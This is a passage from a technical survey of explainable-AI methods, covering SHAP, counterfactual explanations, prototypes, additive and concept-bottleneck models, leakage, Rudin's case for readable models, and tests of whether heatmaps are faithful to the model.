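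The simplest shortcut is to draw a random sample of orders and average over those. The result is right on average, but halving the typical error takes four times as many orders. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP uses a regression instead, much like LIME's. It removes random sets of features, runs the model, and fits a weighted sum, but a version with $s$ of the $d$ features present gets the weight

$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)}$$

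This weight is infinite when all features are present or all are absent, so the weighted sum must match the model exactly in both cases. In the example above, the starting value must therefore be 10 and the two scores must sum to 10. Feature 1 alone added 4 and feature 2 alone added 2, which leaves 4 unexplained. The best fit splits this 4 equally, so the scores are again 6 and 4.

LIME's weighting gives a different result for the same four predictions. If removing a feature halves a version's weight and there is no complexity penalty, the best-fitting weighted sum starts at about 8.2 and gives the features 6.7 and 4.7, for a total of 19.6 rather than 20. LIME gives more weight to what each feature adds when the other is present, because versions that keep the other feature are closer to the original.

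For models made of decision trees, a method called TreeSHAP computes exact scores quickly, but it has to read the trees themselves.

### Baselines and correlated features

A model needs a number for every feature, so the software has to replace a missing feature with some value, and the scores depend on which value it uses. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, show this with a weighted sum of height, weight and gender, where zero replaces a missing feature. If the data record men as 0, a man's gender scores 0. Recording men as 1 instead, and adjusting the model to keep all its predictions the same, changes that score to −10.

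Replacing the missing value with an average removes this oddity for a weighted sum, but the average may be a value no real person has, such as "half male" in a gender column. Most SHAP software therefore fills the gaps with values from a set of real people and averages the predictions. The scores still depend on who is in that set. For example, an old man's predicted risk of dying may be high compared with the whole population but low compared with other old men.

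Correlated features raise a deeper question. Take a model that multiplies $x_1$ by 10 and ignores $x_2$. In the data the two are always equal, both 0 for half the people and both 1 for the rest. For a person with two ones the model predicts 10, which is 5 above average. There are two common ways to share out the 5:

- **Marginal** Shapley values fill in a missing feature without regard to the known ones. Then $x_1$ scores 5 and $x_2$ scores 0.
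- **Conditional** Shapley values fill it in with values that fit the known ones. Knowing $x_2$ then reveals $x_1$, so each scores 2.5.

Chen and colleagues describe a real model that predicted mortality without using body mass index. Conditional values still gave the index high importance because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use.

The marginal values are more faithful here, because changing $x_2$ would not have changed the model's output. But they come from running the model on people with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, who do not exist, and training does nothing to make the model's output sensible for them. Conditional values avoid such people. They can also show that a lender's model uses information about race through some other variable, which an auditor may well want to know. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional values but, because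 these are hard to compute, approximated them by treating the features as independent, which gives the marginal values. A reader who doesn't know which kind of value a SHAP chart shows can't tell whether a high score means that the model used the feature.

### Counterfactual explanations

People refused a loan may care less about how the score breaks down than about what would have got them the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed to tell them that directly. A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have produced a different output, with everything else held constant, and ideally it is the smallest such change. To find one, they solve

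$$\arg\min_{c}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\big(f(c) - y\big)^2 + d(x, c)$$

where $x$ is the original input, $c$ the altered one, $y$ the output the person wants and $d$ a measure of distance. The squared term penalises missing the target. In practice a computer solves the problem for a small $\lambda$ and then raises $\lambda$ step by step until $f(c)$ is close enough to $y$. Wachter and colleagues used an optimiser that needs derivatives, but a search that only queries the model can pursue the same goal.

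For distance, they suggest

$$d(x,c) = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - c_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

where $\text{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, is how far people typically are from the median on feature $k$. Dividing by it makes changes in different units comparable. Adding up absolute differences, and not squares, tends to produce explanations that change only a few features.

A hypothetical bank approves a loan if income minus twice the applicant's debt is at least \$20,000. An applicant with an income of \$40,000 and debts of \$14,000 reaches only \$12,000. An income of \$48,000 would have been enough, and so would debts of \$10,000. If the typical deviation is \$10,000 for income and \$5,000 for debt, both changes have a distance of 0.8. So does earning \$4,000 more and owing \$2,000 less. All three explanations describe the model correctly, and the formula ranks them equally. If the typical deviation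 for income were \$16,000 instead, the raise alone would have the smallest distance, 0.5, even though the bank's rule and the applicant were the same.

The choice of distance can matter a lot, as Wachter and colleagues found with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades. They asked what changes to each student's data would produce an average prediction. One white student had a previous grade average of 2.7 and an entrance-test score of 18.3. With plain squared distance, the answer was to raise the grade average to 8.4, which is impossible. Grades span a smaller range than test scores, so even a huge change in them counted as small. With the distance given above, the answer was to raise the test score to 34.9 and leave the grade average unchanged.

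For black students, the counterfactuals also changed their race to white, which is direct evidence that the network's output depended on race. The white students' counterfactuals left race unchanged, so anyone who saw only those might have wrongly concluded that race played no part. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, partly because a single one may name something the person cannot change.

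Anyone who can query the model can check a counterfactual, which is an advantage over attributions. The applicant submits the altered application and sees whether the model approves it. This makes a counterfactual faithful in a narrow sense, but it describes only the model. In another example, a woman learned that her diabetes risk score would have been 0.51 if her insulin level had been 154.3. She can't conclude that lowering her insulin to that level would make her healthier, or that her other measurements would stay the same if she did.

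The method also works poorly for photographs, because the smallest change that gives an image a different label is often a pattern too faint for people to see. Researchers call these changes adversarial perturbations and use them to fool classifiers. They meet the definition of a counterfactual but explain nothing to the viewer.

### Prototypes and similar examples

Some methods answer with an example instead of scores or changes. Tuia and colleagues define a prototype as an input that somebody has optimised to maximise a chosen output:

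$$x^* = \arg\max_x f(x)$$

To find the prototype of "rooster", a computer can start with random pixels and keep changing them to raise the "rooster" score. The search needs limits on the input. In the two-input network used earlier to illustrate LRP, for example, the output grows forever as the inputs grow, so the network has no prototype unless their size is limited. For images, the permitted range of brightness provides a limit, but nothing in the formula makes the result look like a photograph. It may be a tangle of shapes in which someone expecting a rooster can find a comb. A prototype also describes a label in general, so it doesn't explain why the model gave that label to a particular bird.

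Other researchers use "prototype" for a real case that represents a group. *MetaExplainer* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called Protodash to pick such cases from a dataset. A related approach retrieves the cases most similar to the one in question. The loan applicant might learn that the bank also refused somebody with an income of \$41,000 and debts of \$14,000. Real cases are easy to grasp, and they can expose a bad label in the training data. But the reader must guess which resemblance mattered, and the choice of cases depends on how the software measures similarity. Two scans may look alike to a doctor because of the shape of a lung, while the model reacted to something else in both. Comparing cases by the values of the model's hidden units would come closer to what the model uses, but that again requires access to the model's internals.

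### Matching the method to the question

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pairs attributions with the questions "why?" and "why not?", counterfactuals with "how to?", and examples with "what else?". In that meta-analysis, the type of explanation made no significant difference to people's performance. Chari and colleagues automated a similar matching. A language model classifies the user's question, and software then runs SHAP, a counterfactual method or Protodash, depending on the classification. The table includes the methods that need access to the network, for comparison.

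| Method | Takes in | Returns | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | Derivatives | A score per input | Which small change would affect the output most? | Doesn't show what produced the output |
| LRP | Weights and unit values | A share of the output per input | What produced this output? | Depends on the propagation rules |
| Integrated gradients | Derivatives and a baseline | A share of the difference from the baseline | Why this output and not the baseline's? | Depends on the baseline |
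| LIME | Queries and a neighbourhood | A few coefficients | Which pieces matter near this input? | Can reverse when the neighbourhood changes |
| SHAP | Queries and background data | A share of the difference from the average prediction | Why is this prediction above or below average? | Uses unrealistic inputs or credits unused features |
| Counterfactual | Queries, a target and a distance | An altered input | What would have changed the decision? | Many answers are equally valid |
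| Optimised prototype | Queries or derivatives, and limits on the input | An artificial input | Which input scores highest for this label? | May resemble nothing real |
| Similar examples | A dataset and a measure of similarity | Real cases | Which other cases are like this one? | Doesn't show which resemblance mattered |

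## Models built to be readable

All the methods so far explain a model after training, and their explanations depend on choices, such as a baseline or a neighbourhood, that the model doesn't determine. A developer can avoid this by training a model that is readable by design. The simplest kind is a weighted sum, but it is crude. For example, in a weighted sum that predicts risk from age, each extra year has to add the same amount of risk at 30 as at 80.

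### Adding up curves

A generalised additive model replaces each weight with a curve. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, used a version that also has terms for pairs of variables:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

In a model that predicts death, $E[y]$ is the probability $p$ that the patient dies, and $g$ converts it to log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The constant $\beta_0$ is the starting score, each $f_j$ is a curve for one variable, and each $f_{ij}$ is a surface for two variables, which can be drawn as a coloured grid. The software fits the curves first, then ranks pairs of variables by how much of the remaining error they explain and keeps the best few. Each curve and surface averages zero over the training patients, so a positive value means more risk than usual.

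Caruana and colleagues trained such a model on pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom died. Its age curve is flat at about −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero at about 70, reaches +0.35 at 86 and then levels off. These values are in log odds, so a doctor can convert them into a risk of death. A patient who is average apart from age starts at −2.2, or 10%. Being 86 raises the score to −1.85, or 14%, and being under 50 lowers the risk to 8%. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which would raise the 86-year-old's risk to about 30%. The model calculates its predictions from these same numbers, so there is no separate explanation that could be unfaithful.

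The curves can still mislead a reader about medicine. The age curve jumps at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement or a change of health insurance could explain the jump at 67. The jump at 86 may mean that doctors treat very old patients differently, or it may be an artefact. The researchers warn that the curves show correlations, and that adding or removing one variable and retraining would change some of the other curves.

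### The pneumonia case

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which is a weighted sum. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, so 0.5 is guessing.)

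The project also tried a less accurate system that learned explicit rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The rule matched the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that used the rule to send asthmatics home would have taken away the treatment that made their risk low.

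The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They knew several ways to repair this, such as retraining without the asthma variable, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed repair. For example, if pregnant women also got aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they only had to change one weight to correct it.

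Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 variables. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The original project had missed these two effects, which may have the same cause as the asthma effect. The heart-rate curve had a strange shape because the data contained no rates between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently recorded every normal rate as zero.

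An expert can edit the asthma term by setting it to zero or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Since every term averages zero, deleting one leaves the average prediction roughly unchanged. But the data aren't enough to determine how high a redrawn asthma term should be, because few of the asthmatics in it went without intensive care. The edited model would probably also score worse on the test patients, who had received the same care as the training patients, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have found the fault in the original. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana points out that the unedited model is right for a health insurer that wants to predict what happens to patients under current care, but wrong for a hospital deciding on treatment.

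Samek and colleagues retell the case differently. In their version, the model learned that asthmatic patients with heart problems had a much lower risk than "healthy persons", but everyone in the data had pneumonia, and the original rule was about asthma alone. The heart problems may come from a later conference abstract, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, which lists heart disease as another condition that seemed to lower the risk. More importantly, they use the case to argue for explaining black boxes, although nobody explained the neural network. A readable model exposed the pattern, and the researchers inferred that the network shared it. The case supports training a readable model on the same data, at least as a check on the data, but it is not evidence that a heatmap or a list of attributions would have revealed the problem.

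The additive model was also accurate. On 4,352 test patients its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. Caruana and colleagues did not list a neural network, but they report that the old networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, which would give them about the same AUC as the additive model.

Caruana and colleagues then predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using nearly 4,000 variables. The additive model (0.783) again matched boosted trees (0.784), but it had more than 4,000 terms. Nobody can read that many curves, so for each of three patients the researchers showed only the six terms that had added most to the patient's risk. Reading a model this large is much like reading a list of attributions, except that the scores are exact.

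### Predicting through named concepts

Additive models need variables that mean something to people. A curve for the brightness of one pixel would tell a radiologist nothing. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the task into two stages:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

A deep network $g$ takes the image $x$ and scores a list of named concepts $\hat{c}$, such as "bone spur" or "narrow joint space". A smaller model $f$ then predicts the answer $\hat{y}$, here the severity of knee arthritis, from the concept scores alone. Training requires images that people have labelled with both the concepts and the answer.

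Tuia and colleagues present a landscape model as an example of interpretability by design. The model, described in *Semantically Interpretable Activation Maps* (Marcos, Lobry and Tuia, 2019), predicts how beautiful people find a British landscape, using photographs that volunteers had rated from 1 to 10. Nobody had labelled what was in these photographs, so the researchers took 33 attributes, such as "ocean", "rugged" and "wire", from a different image collection and trained one network on both collections. The network maps where each attribute appears in a picture, and a weighted sum of the maps gives the beauty score. The weights depend on position, so farmland slightly raises the score in the lower half of a picture but lowers it in the top third.

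Many of the model's errors are easy to interpret. It rated one lake too low because it misclassified a reflection as a road, and another too high because it misclassified a reflection as ice. Other errors come from gaps in the list of attributes. The model had an attribute for transport but none for the charm of a vintage tram, and it rated a landfill too high because it detected rugged ground but had no attribute for rubbish.

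In a weighted sum, an attribute always counts the same, whatever surrounds it. Marcos, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Contextual Semantic Interpretability*, therefore combined attributes into groups by multiplication:

$$z_i = \prod_j a_j^{G_{ij}}$$

Here $a_j$ is the model's probability that attribute $j$ is present, and $G_{ij}$ is that attribute's share of group $i$, with the shares adding up to 1. If a group consisted of "snow" and "mountain" in equal parts, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 would give it a value of $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.4} = 0.6$, and the value would be zero if either probability were zero. The trained model uses only 27 of the original 102 attributes, in nine groups, so a reader can take in the whole model from one diagram.

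### Correcting a concept

A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image can overwrite the model's value for that concept, and the model then recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this without radiologists, by filling in the true labels. Correcting two concepts per x-ray reduced the typical error on a four-grade scale from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. Such a correction fixes only one prediction, as *Posthoc Concept Bottleneck Models* points out, whereas an edit to the asthma curve changes the prediction for every future patient with asthma.

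Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, tested corrections on pictures of fictional robots whose body parts determine their type. A black box identified 88% of the robots correctly. A bottleneck model with the right list of concepts identified 84.5%, and 92% after perfect corrections. A simulated expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time raised the model's accuracy to 88.6% by correcting up to one uncertain concept per robot, but to only 86% by correcting all of them. So an expert who makes mistakes can do harm by checking too much. When the list left out some foot shapes, the model stayed about two points behind the black box even after perfect corrections, because nobody can correct a concept that isn't on the list.

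### Leakage

Correction also depends on a concept score meaning what its name suggests. Suppose a model has to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even from just two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The correct answer to both is no for a 9 and for a 0, so the correct answers don't distinguish the two digits. But the first stage outputs decimals. A 9 looks a little like a 4 and might score 0.08 on "is a 4", while a 0 scores 0.001. The second stage can learn that 0.08 usually means a 9, and answer "odd". The prediction is right, but anyone who reads the concepts will misunderstand how the model reached it.

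Researchers call this leakage. Formally, a concept leaks when its score carries more information about the answer than its true label does:

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found that leakage also occurred with random concepts and grew with their number. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that enough random concepts can preserve a bottleneck's accuracy. A bottleneck model can therefore be accurate without using the meaning of its concepts.

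Leakage has become more important because developers now often have large pretrained models label the concepts, which is expensive to do by hand. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) warns that leakage is hard to detect because it need not reduce accuracy. In the robot experiment, Skirzyński and colleagues had CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text, label the concepts. Replacing all the uncertain concept scores with the true values then reduced the bottleneck model's accuracy from 72% to 54%. To find out why, they rounded the model's own scores to yes or no. This left its answers about the concepts unchanged, but accuracy fell by a similar amount because the model had been relying on the scores' decimal values.

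Another test shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model, which should then do no better than guessing. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), an earlier model that learns its concepts without human labels failed this test badly, while the paper's own model showed no sign of leakage.

One remedy is to train the second stage separately on the true yes-or-no labels, so that it can't learn to use the extra information in the decimals. This lowers accuracy when the concepts don't cover everything that matters, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defends some leakage for that reason.

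The first stage also remains a black box. A model may detect "bone spur" from a mark that one hospital puts on its x-rays, and the concept score would look the same as if it had detected the spur itself. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used post-hoc methods on this stage and found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the images.

### Rudin's argument

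The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation can't agree with the black box on every input, because if it did, it would be a readable model that could replace the black box. So the explanation must be wrong somewhere, and its reader doesn't know where. Rudin also calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth for data whose variables have clear meanings. Many models usually fit such data about equally well, and some of them are likely to be readable. Rudin concludes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if a readable model performs as well.

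The first part of this argument is strongest against methods like LIME, which build a simple imitation of the model. It is weaker against SHAP, whose scores summarise the model, because a summary can be correct without being complete. Leakage also shows that a model can look readable and still mislead its readers, and a readable model's errors may be harder to notice. But the conclusion doesn't depend on explanations being useless. If two models are equally accurate, it is hard to see why a hospital should prefer the one it can't read, so the case for readable models depends on how often they are as accurate as the alternatives.

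### Does readability cost accuracy?

Tuia and colleagues write that several applications have shown that explainability no longer reduces accuracy, but they cite none. For the opposite view, that explainability does reduce accuracy, they cite Rudin's paper, which argues against that view. Their own example, the landscape model, was slightly less accurate than a black box.

| Task | Measure | Readable model | Readable, stages trained separately | Black box |
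|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia deaths | AUC, higher is better | 0.858 | – | 0.849 |
| Return to hospital | AUC, higher is better | 0.783 | – | 0.784 |
| Arthritis in knee x-rays | Typical error, lower is better | 0.418 | 0.435 | 0.441 |
| Bird species in photographs | Share wrong, lower is better | 19.9% | 24.0% | 17.5% |
| Landscape beauty, 33 attributes | Typical error, lower is better | 1.01 | 1.24 | 0.987 |
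| Landscape beauty, grouped attributes | Typical error, lower is better | 1.018 | – | 0.940 |
| Robots, incomplete concepts, no corrections | Share right, higher is better | 77.6% | – | 88% |

The two hospital datasets support Rudin's claim for tables of meaningful variables, but the black boxes in that comparison date from 2015 or earlier. *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model* (Hollmann et al., 2025) introduced a version of TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on millions of artificial tables, that beat carefully tuned boosted trees on tables of up to 10,000 rows. Additive models that only tie with boosted trees may well do worse than TabPFN on small tables.

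For images, the result depends on whether the concepts cover the task. They do for knees, because radiologists use the same features to assign the grade. The bottleneck model matched the black box even with separate training, and it needed only about a quarter of the x-rays. Bird species and landscape beauty are harder to reduce to a list of concepts. The readable models came close to the black box only when the researchers trained both stages together, which can also let information leak through the concept scores. In the landscape model, joint training also made the attribute detector more accurate, so leakage probably doesn't explain all of the gain, but Marcos, Lobry and Tuia did not test for it.

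A readable model's small loss of accuracy on test data may also overstate its disadvantage on other data. Marcos, Fong and colleagues applied their grouped model and the black box to 1.7 million Flickr photographs and compared the average predictions for each area with volunteers' ratings of that area. The readable model had slightly smaller errors but ranked the areas slightly less well. The researchers suspect that the black box had led on the test data partly because it fit quirks of the original collection. Koh and colleagues found a larger advantage for their readable bottleneck model when they gave each bird species its own type of background in training and changed the backgrounds in testing. The bottleneck model got 48% of the birds wrong, and the black box got 63% wrong.

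Readable models can far outperform black boxes when people already know the rule that connects the concepts to the answer. Skirzyński and colleagues had models check pictures of completed Sudoku grids and leave uncertain ones to a person, with a target of 99% accuracy on the rest. The bottleneck model, which checked the 27 rows, columns and blocks as separate concepts, could decide 80% of the grids. The black box had to learn the whole rule from examples and could decide fewer than 3%.

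Developers now use the same design with language models. In what Skirzyński and colleagues call typed decision models, a language model answers a fixed list of questions, for example about whether a software agent may take its next action. A rule written by the developer then turns the answers into a decision. People can read the rule and check each answer, but the language model is still a black box.

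## Testing whether an explanation is true to the model

A radiologist can judge whether a heatmap is plausible by checking whether it marks the tumour, but cannot see whether it is faithful to the model. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues argue, much as Rudin did, that a post-hoc explanation of a black box is always either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, by changing the input, the network or the training data and checking whether the explanation fits what happens.

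### Destroying the highest-scoring inputs

If a method has found the pixels that matter, destroying them should hurt the prediction more than destroying others. Samek and colleagues used this to compare LRP with sensitivity analysis:

1. Sort the patches of an image by their scores, highest first.
2. Replace the top patch with random values.
3. Run the network again and record its score for the original label.
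4. Repeat with the next patch.

The result is the average loss over $K$ steps,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(f(x)-f(x^{(k)})\big)$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements. A larger loss means a better explanation. Samek and colleagues ran the test on 5,040 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, with patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The network's score fell much faster when LRP chose the patches. They also deleted words from 4,154 newsgroup messages, and accuracy again fell further under LRP. They concluded that LRP "objectively" gives better explanations.

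The two-input network used earlier to illustrate LRP suggests a narrower conclusion. For the input (1, 6), its output was 7.5, and LRP ranked $x_2$ first while sensitivity analysis ranked $x_1$ first. Setting $x_2$ to zero cuts the output to 3, while setting $x_1$ to zero only cuts it to 6, which matches LRP's ranking. But lowering $x_1$ by 0.1 reduces the output by 0.3, while lowering $x_2$ by 0.1 reduces it by only 0.075, which matches the ranking from sensitivity analysis. Sensitivity analysis only measures the effect of small changes, so the test favours LRP partly because replacing a whole patch is a large change.

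A more common objection is that photographs with squares of coloured static are unlike the training data, so the score may fall even if the static covered no evidence for the label. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) addressed this with a variant called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It removes the highest-scoring pixels from every image and trains a new network on the damaged images. Because the new network was trained with the damage, if it is less accurate, the missing pixels must have carried information. The test takes a lot of computation, because the researchers train five networks for each combination of method and amount of damage.

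*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. With integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and a version of SHAP for neural networks, accuracy didn't drop until 70% of the pixels were removed. Grad-CAM and three other methods found pixels that mattered. But simply smoothing one method's heatmaps improved its result. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a network can probably fill in scattered gaps more easily than one large hole, which favours methods that mark large blobs.

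Retraining can also make ROAR give a faithful heatmap a bad score. Suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia from a mark that one hospital prints on its x-rays, and a heatmap correctly highlights the mark. If we remove the mark from every image and retrain, the new network may learn to use the lungs instead, and accuracy will hardly change. The paper that introduced ROAR acknowledges that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that because ROAR trains new networks, it mostly measures whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. Someone who wants to catch a shortcut in a particular network is better off testing that network without retraining, on inputs altered as little as possible.

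### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heatmaps by changing the network while keeping the image the same. They first replaced the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that reflects that learning has to change. In a second check, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them. This network can only guess on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of one trained on the correct labels.

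Sensitivity analysis and Grad-CAM passed both checks, but guided backpropagation did not. It works like sensitivity analysis, except that it discards negative values at every ReLU on the backward pass. Its heatmaps stayed the same no matter how many layers the researchers scrambled, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model.

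With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the heatmap after several more rounds of randomization. The bird stayed visible because both methods multiply by the input. In a picture of a handwritten digit, for example, the background pixels are zero, so their scores are zero whatever the weights are, and the shape of the digit appears in the heatmap of any network. Someone judging by eye could easily accept a heatmap from a network that had learned nothing.

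Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that LRP with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ also failed, and explained why. Under this rule, every unit passes its relevance down in positive shares only. Suppose each layer has two units, A and B, and each unit sends 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other. If all the relevance starts at A, the split between A and B is 60 to 40 one layer down, then 52 to 48, then 50.4 to 49.6. If it starts at B, the splits are reversed, so after three layers the relevance is divided almost equally wherever it started.

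Sixt and colleagues proved that this happens under fairly mild conditions. Each backward step multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries, and a long product of such matrices approaches the form $c\gamma^{T}$, where $c$ and $\gamma$ are vectors. For any starting relevance $v$,

$$c\gamma^{T}v = (\gamma^{T}v)\,c$$

which is always a multiple of $c$. The last layers can then change only how bright the heatmap is, although they are the layers that choose the label. In one photograph of a cat and a dog, the heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical.

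Basic LRP preserves the influence of later layers, but its heatmaps are noisy. The common setting $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ lost that influence. Much higher values preserved it but brought back the noise. Of the methods that modify the backward pass in this way, only DeepLIFT passed. It works with differences from a reference input and lets positive and negative relevance affect each other.

### The reply from LRP's developers

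Samek and several other developers of LRP responded in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022). They repeated the perturbation test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, but blurred the patches so that the damaged images looked more natural. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat sensitivity analysis, gradient times input and integrated gradients, even though the randomisation check had ranked guided backpropagation below all three.

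Binder and colleagues blame the check, for two reasons. First, it gives heatmaps better scores for changing, and they prove that random noise gets an almost perfect score, so a noisy method can do well without being faithful. Second, scrambling the upper layers leaves much of the network as it was. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layer can use it, and a faithful heatmap should give it low values both before and after the scrambling. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged. When the researchers scrambled one layer of such a network, its output scores for 1,000 labels still correlated with the original ones, so a faithful heatmap should stay similar too. They accept the check as a yes-or-no test of whether the weights affect an explanation, but not as a way to rank methods.

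This is a good argument against the ranking, but it doesn't account for the cat and dog example, because nobody had scrambled that network and its two outputs were different. A method can apparently find regions that matter to a network without showing which label they matter for. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers one theory for all these results. It holds that methods like LRP with $\alpha = 1$ align their scores with the input, which makes the heatmaps easy to read and helps them do well in perturbation tests, but also makes them insensitive to the weights.

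### Benchmarks with a known answer

None of these tests compares a heatmap with the right answer, because nobody knows the right answer for an ordinary photograph. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) avoided this problem by putting two objects, a digit and a shape, into the same picture. One network learned to name the digit and another the shape, so a faithful heatmap should mark the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. Both sensitivity analysis and guided backpropagation did this, and their heatmaps for a random network looked different from those for either trained network. So guided backpropagation's failure in 2018 depended at least partly on the task.

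Geoscientists need such benchmarks. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Applications of Explainable artificial intelligence in Earth system science*, counted 285 publications in their field that used XAI by the end of 2023, and they still list faithfulness among the unsolved technical problems. Antonios Mamalakis and colleagues built a benchmark from maps of sea-surface temperature. They applied a known curve to the temperature at each point and added up the results to get an artificial target. Each point's true contribution is the value of its curve, so they could train a network to predict the target and compare every heatmap with the true contributions. This works only if the network has learned the curves almost perfectly, since otherwise the true contributions to the target may not match what the network computes. In a later benchmark, they found that some methods lost the sign of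 a contribution and others gave no score to any input whose value was zero.

When the correct explanation isn't known, a user may compare several methods and hope that they agree. The comparison by Higgs and colleagues showed that how often they agree depends on the methods. Disagreement doesn't prove that one of them is wrong, because they may measure different things. Agreement also isn't strong evidence that they are right, because some methods are nearly the same calculation. Gradient times input and LRP with a small $\epsilon$ agree for this reason.

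### What attribution scores leave open

Even an exact score may not give people the information they want. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. It is linear if the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. The proof applies to any "moderately rich" class of models, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

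Two models with a single input make this easier to see:

$$f_A(x) = 0.5x, \qquad f_B(x) = 2x - 3\,\text{ReLU}(x-1)$$

Two models with a single input $x$ can both output 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 2$, even though increasing $x$ further raises the output of the first and lowers the output of the second. With a baseline of 0, any complete method, meaning one whose scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, gives $x = 2$ a score of 1 in both cases. If $x$ is an applicant's income, a positive score therefore doesn't show whether a higher income would help.

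The theorem proves that these methods can fail, not that they fail on every model. If we know that a model is a weighted sum, its scores do show which way the output will move. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what we want to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. In this example, running the model once more with a slightly higher income would be enough.

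Scores can also mislead people about the world even when they are true of the model. Suppose a model has to estimate a lorry's cargo, $z = 3$ tonnes. The lorry itself weighs $n = 2$ tonnes, and a lorry's own weight is unrelated to how much cargo it carries, so $n$ is noise. The model receives the weight of the loaded lorry, $x_1 = z + n = 5$, and the weight of the empty one, $x_2 = n = 2$. It correctly computes the cargo as $x_1 - x_2 = 3$. The usual attribution method for a weighted sum multiplies each input by its coefficient, which gives $x_1$ a score of 5 and $x_2$ a score of −2.

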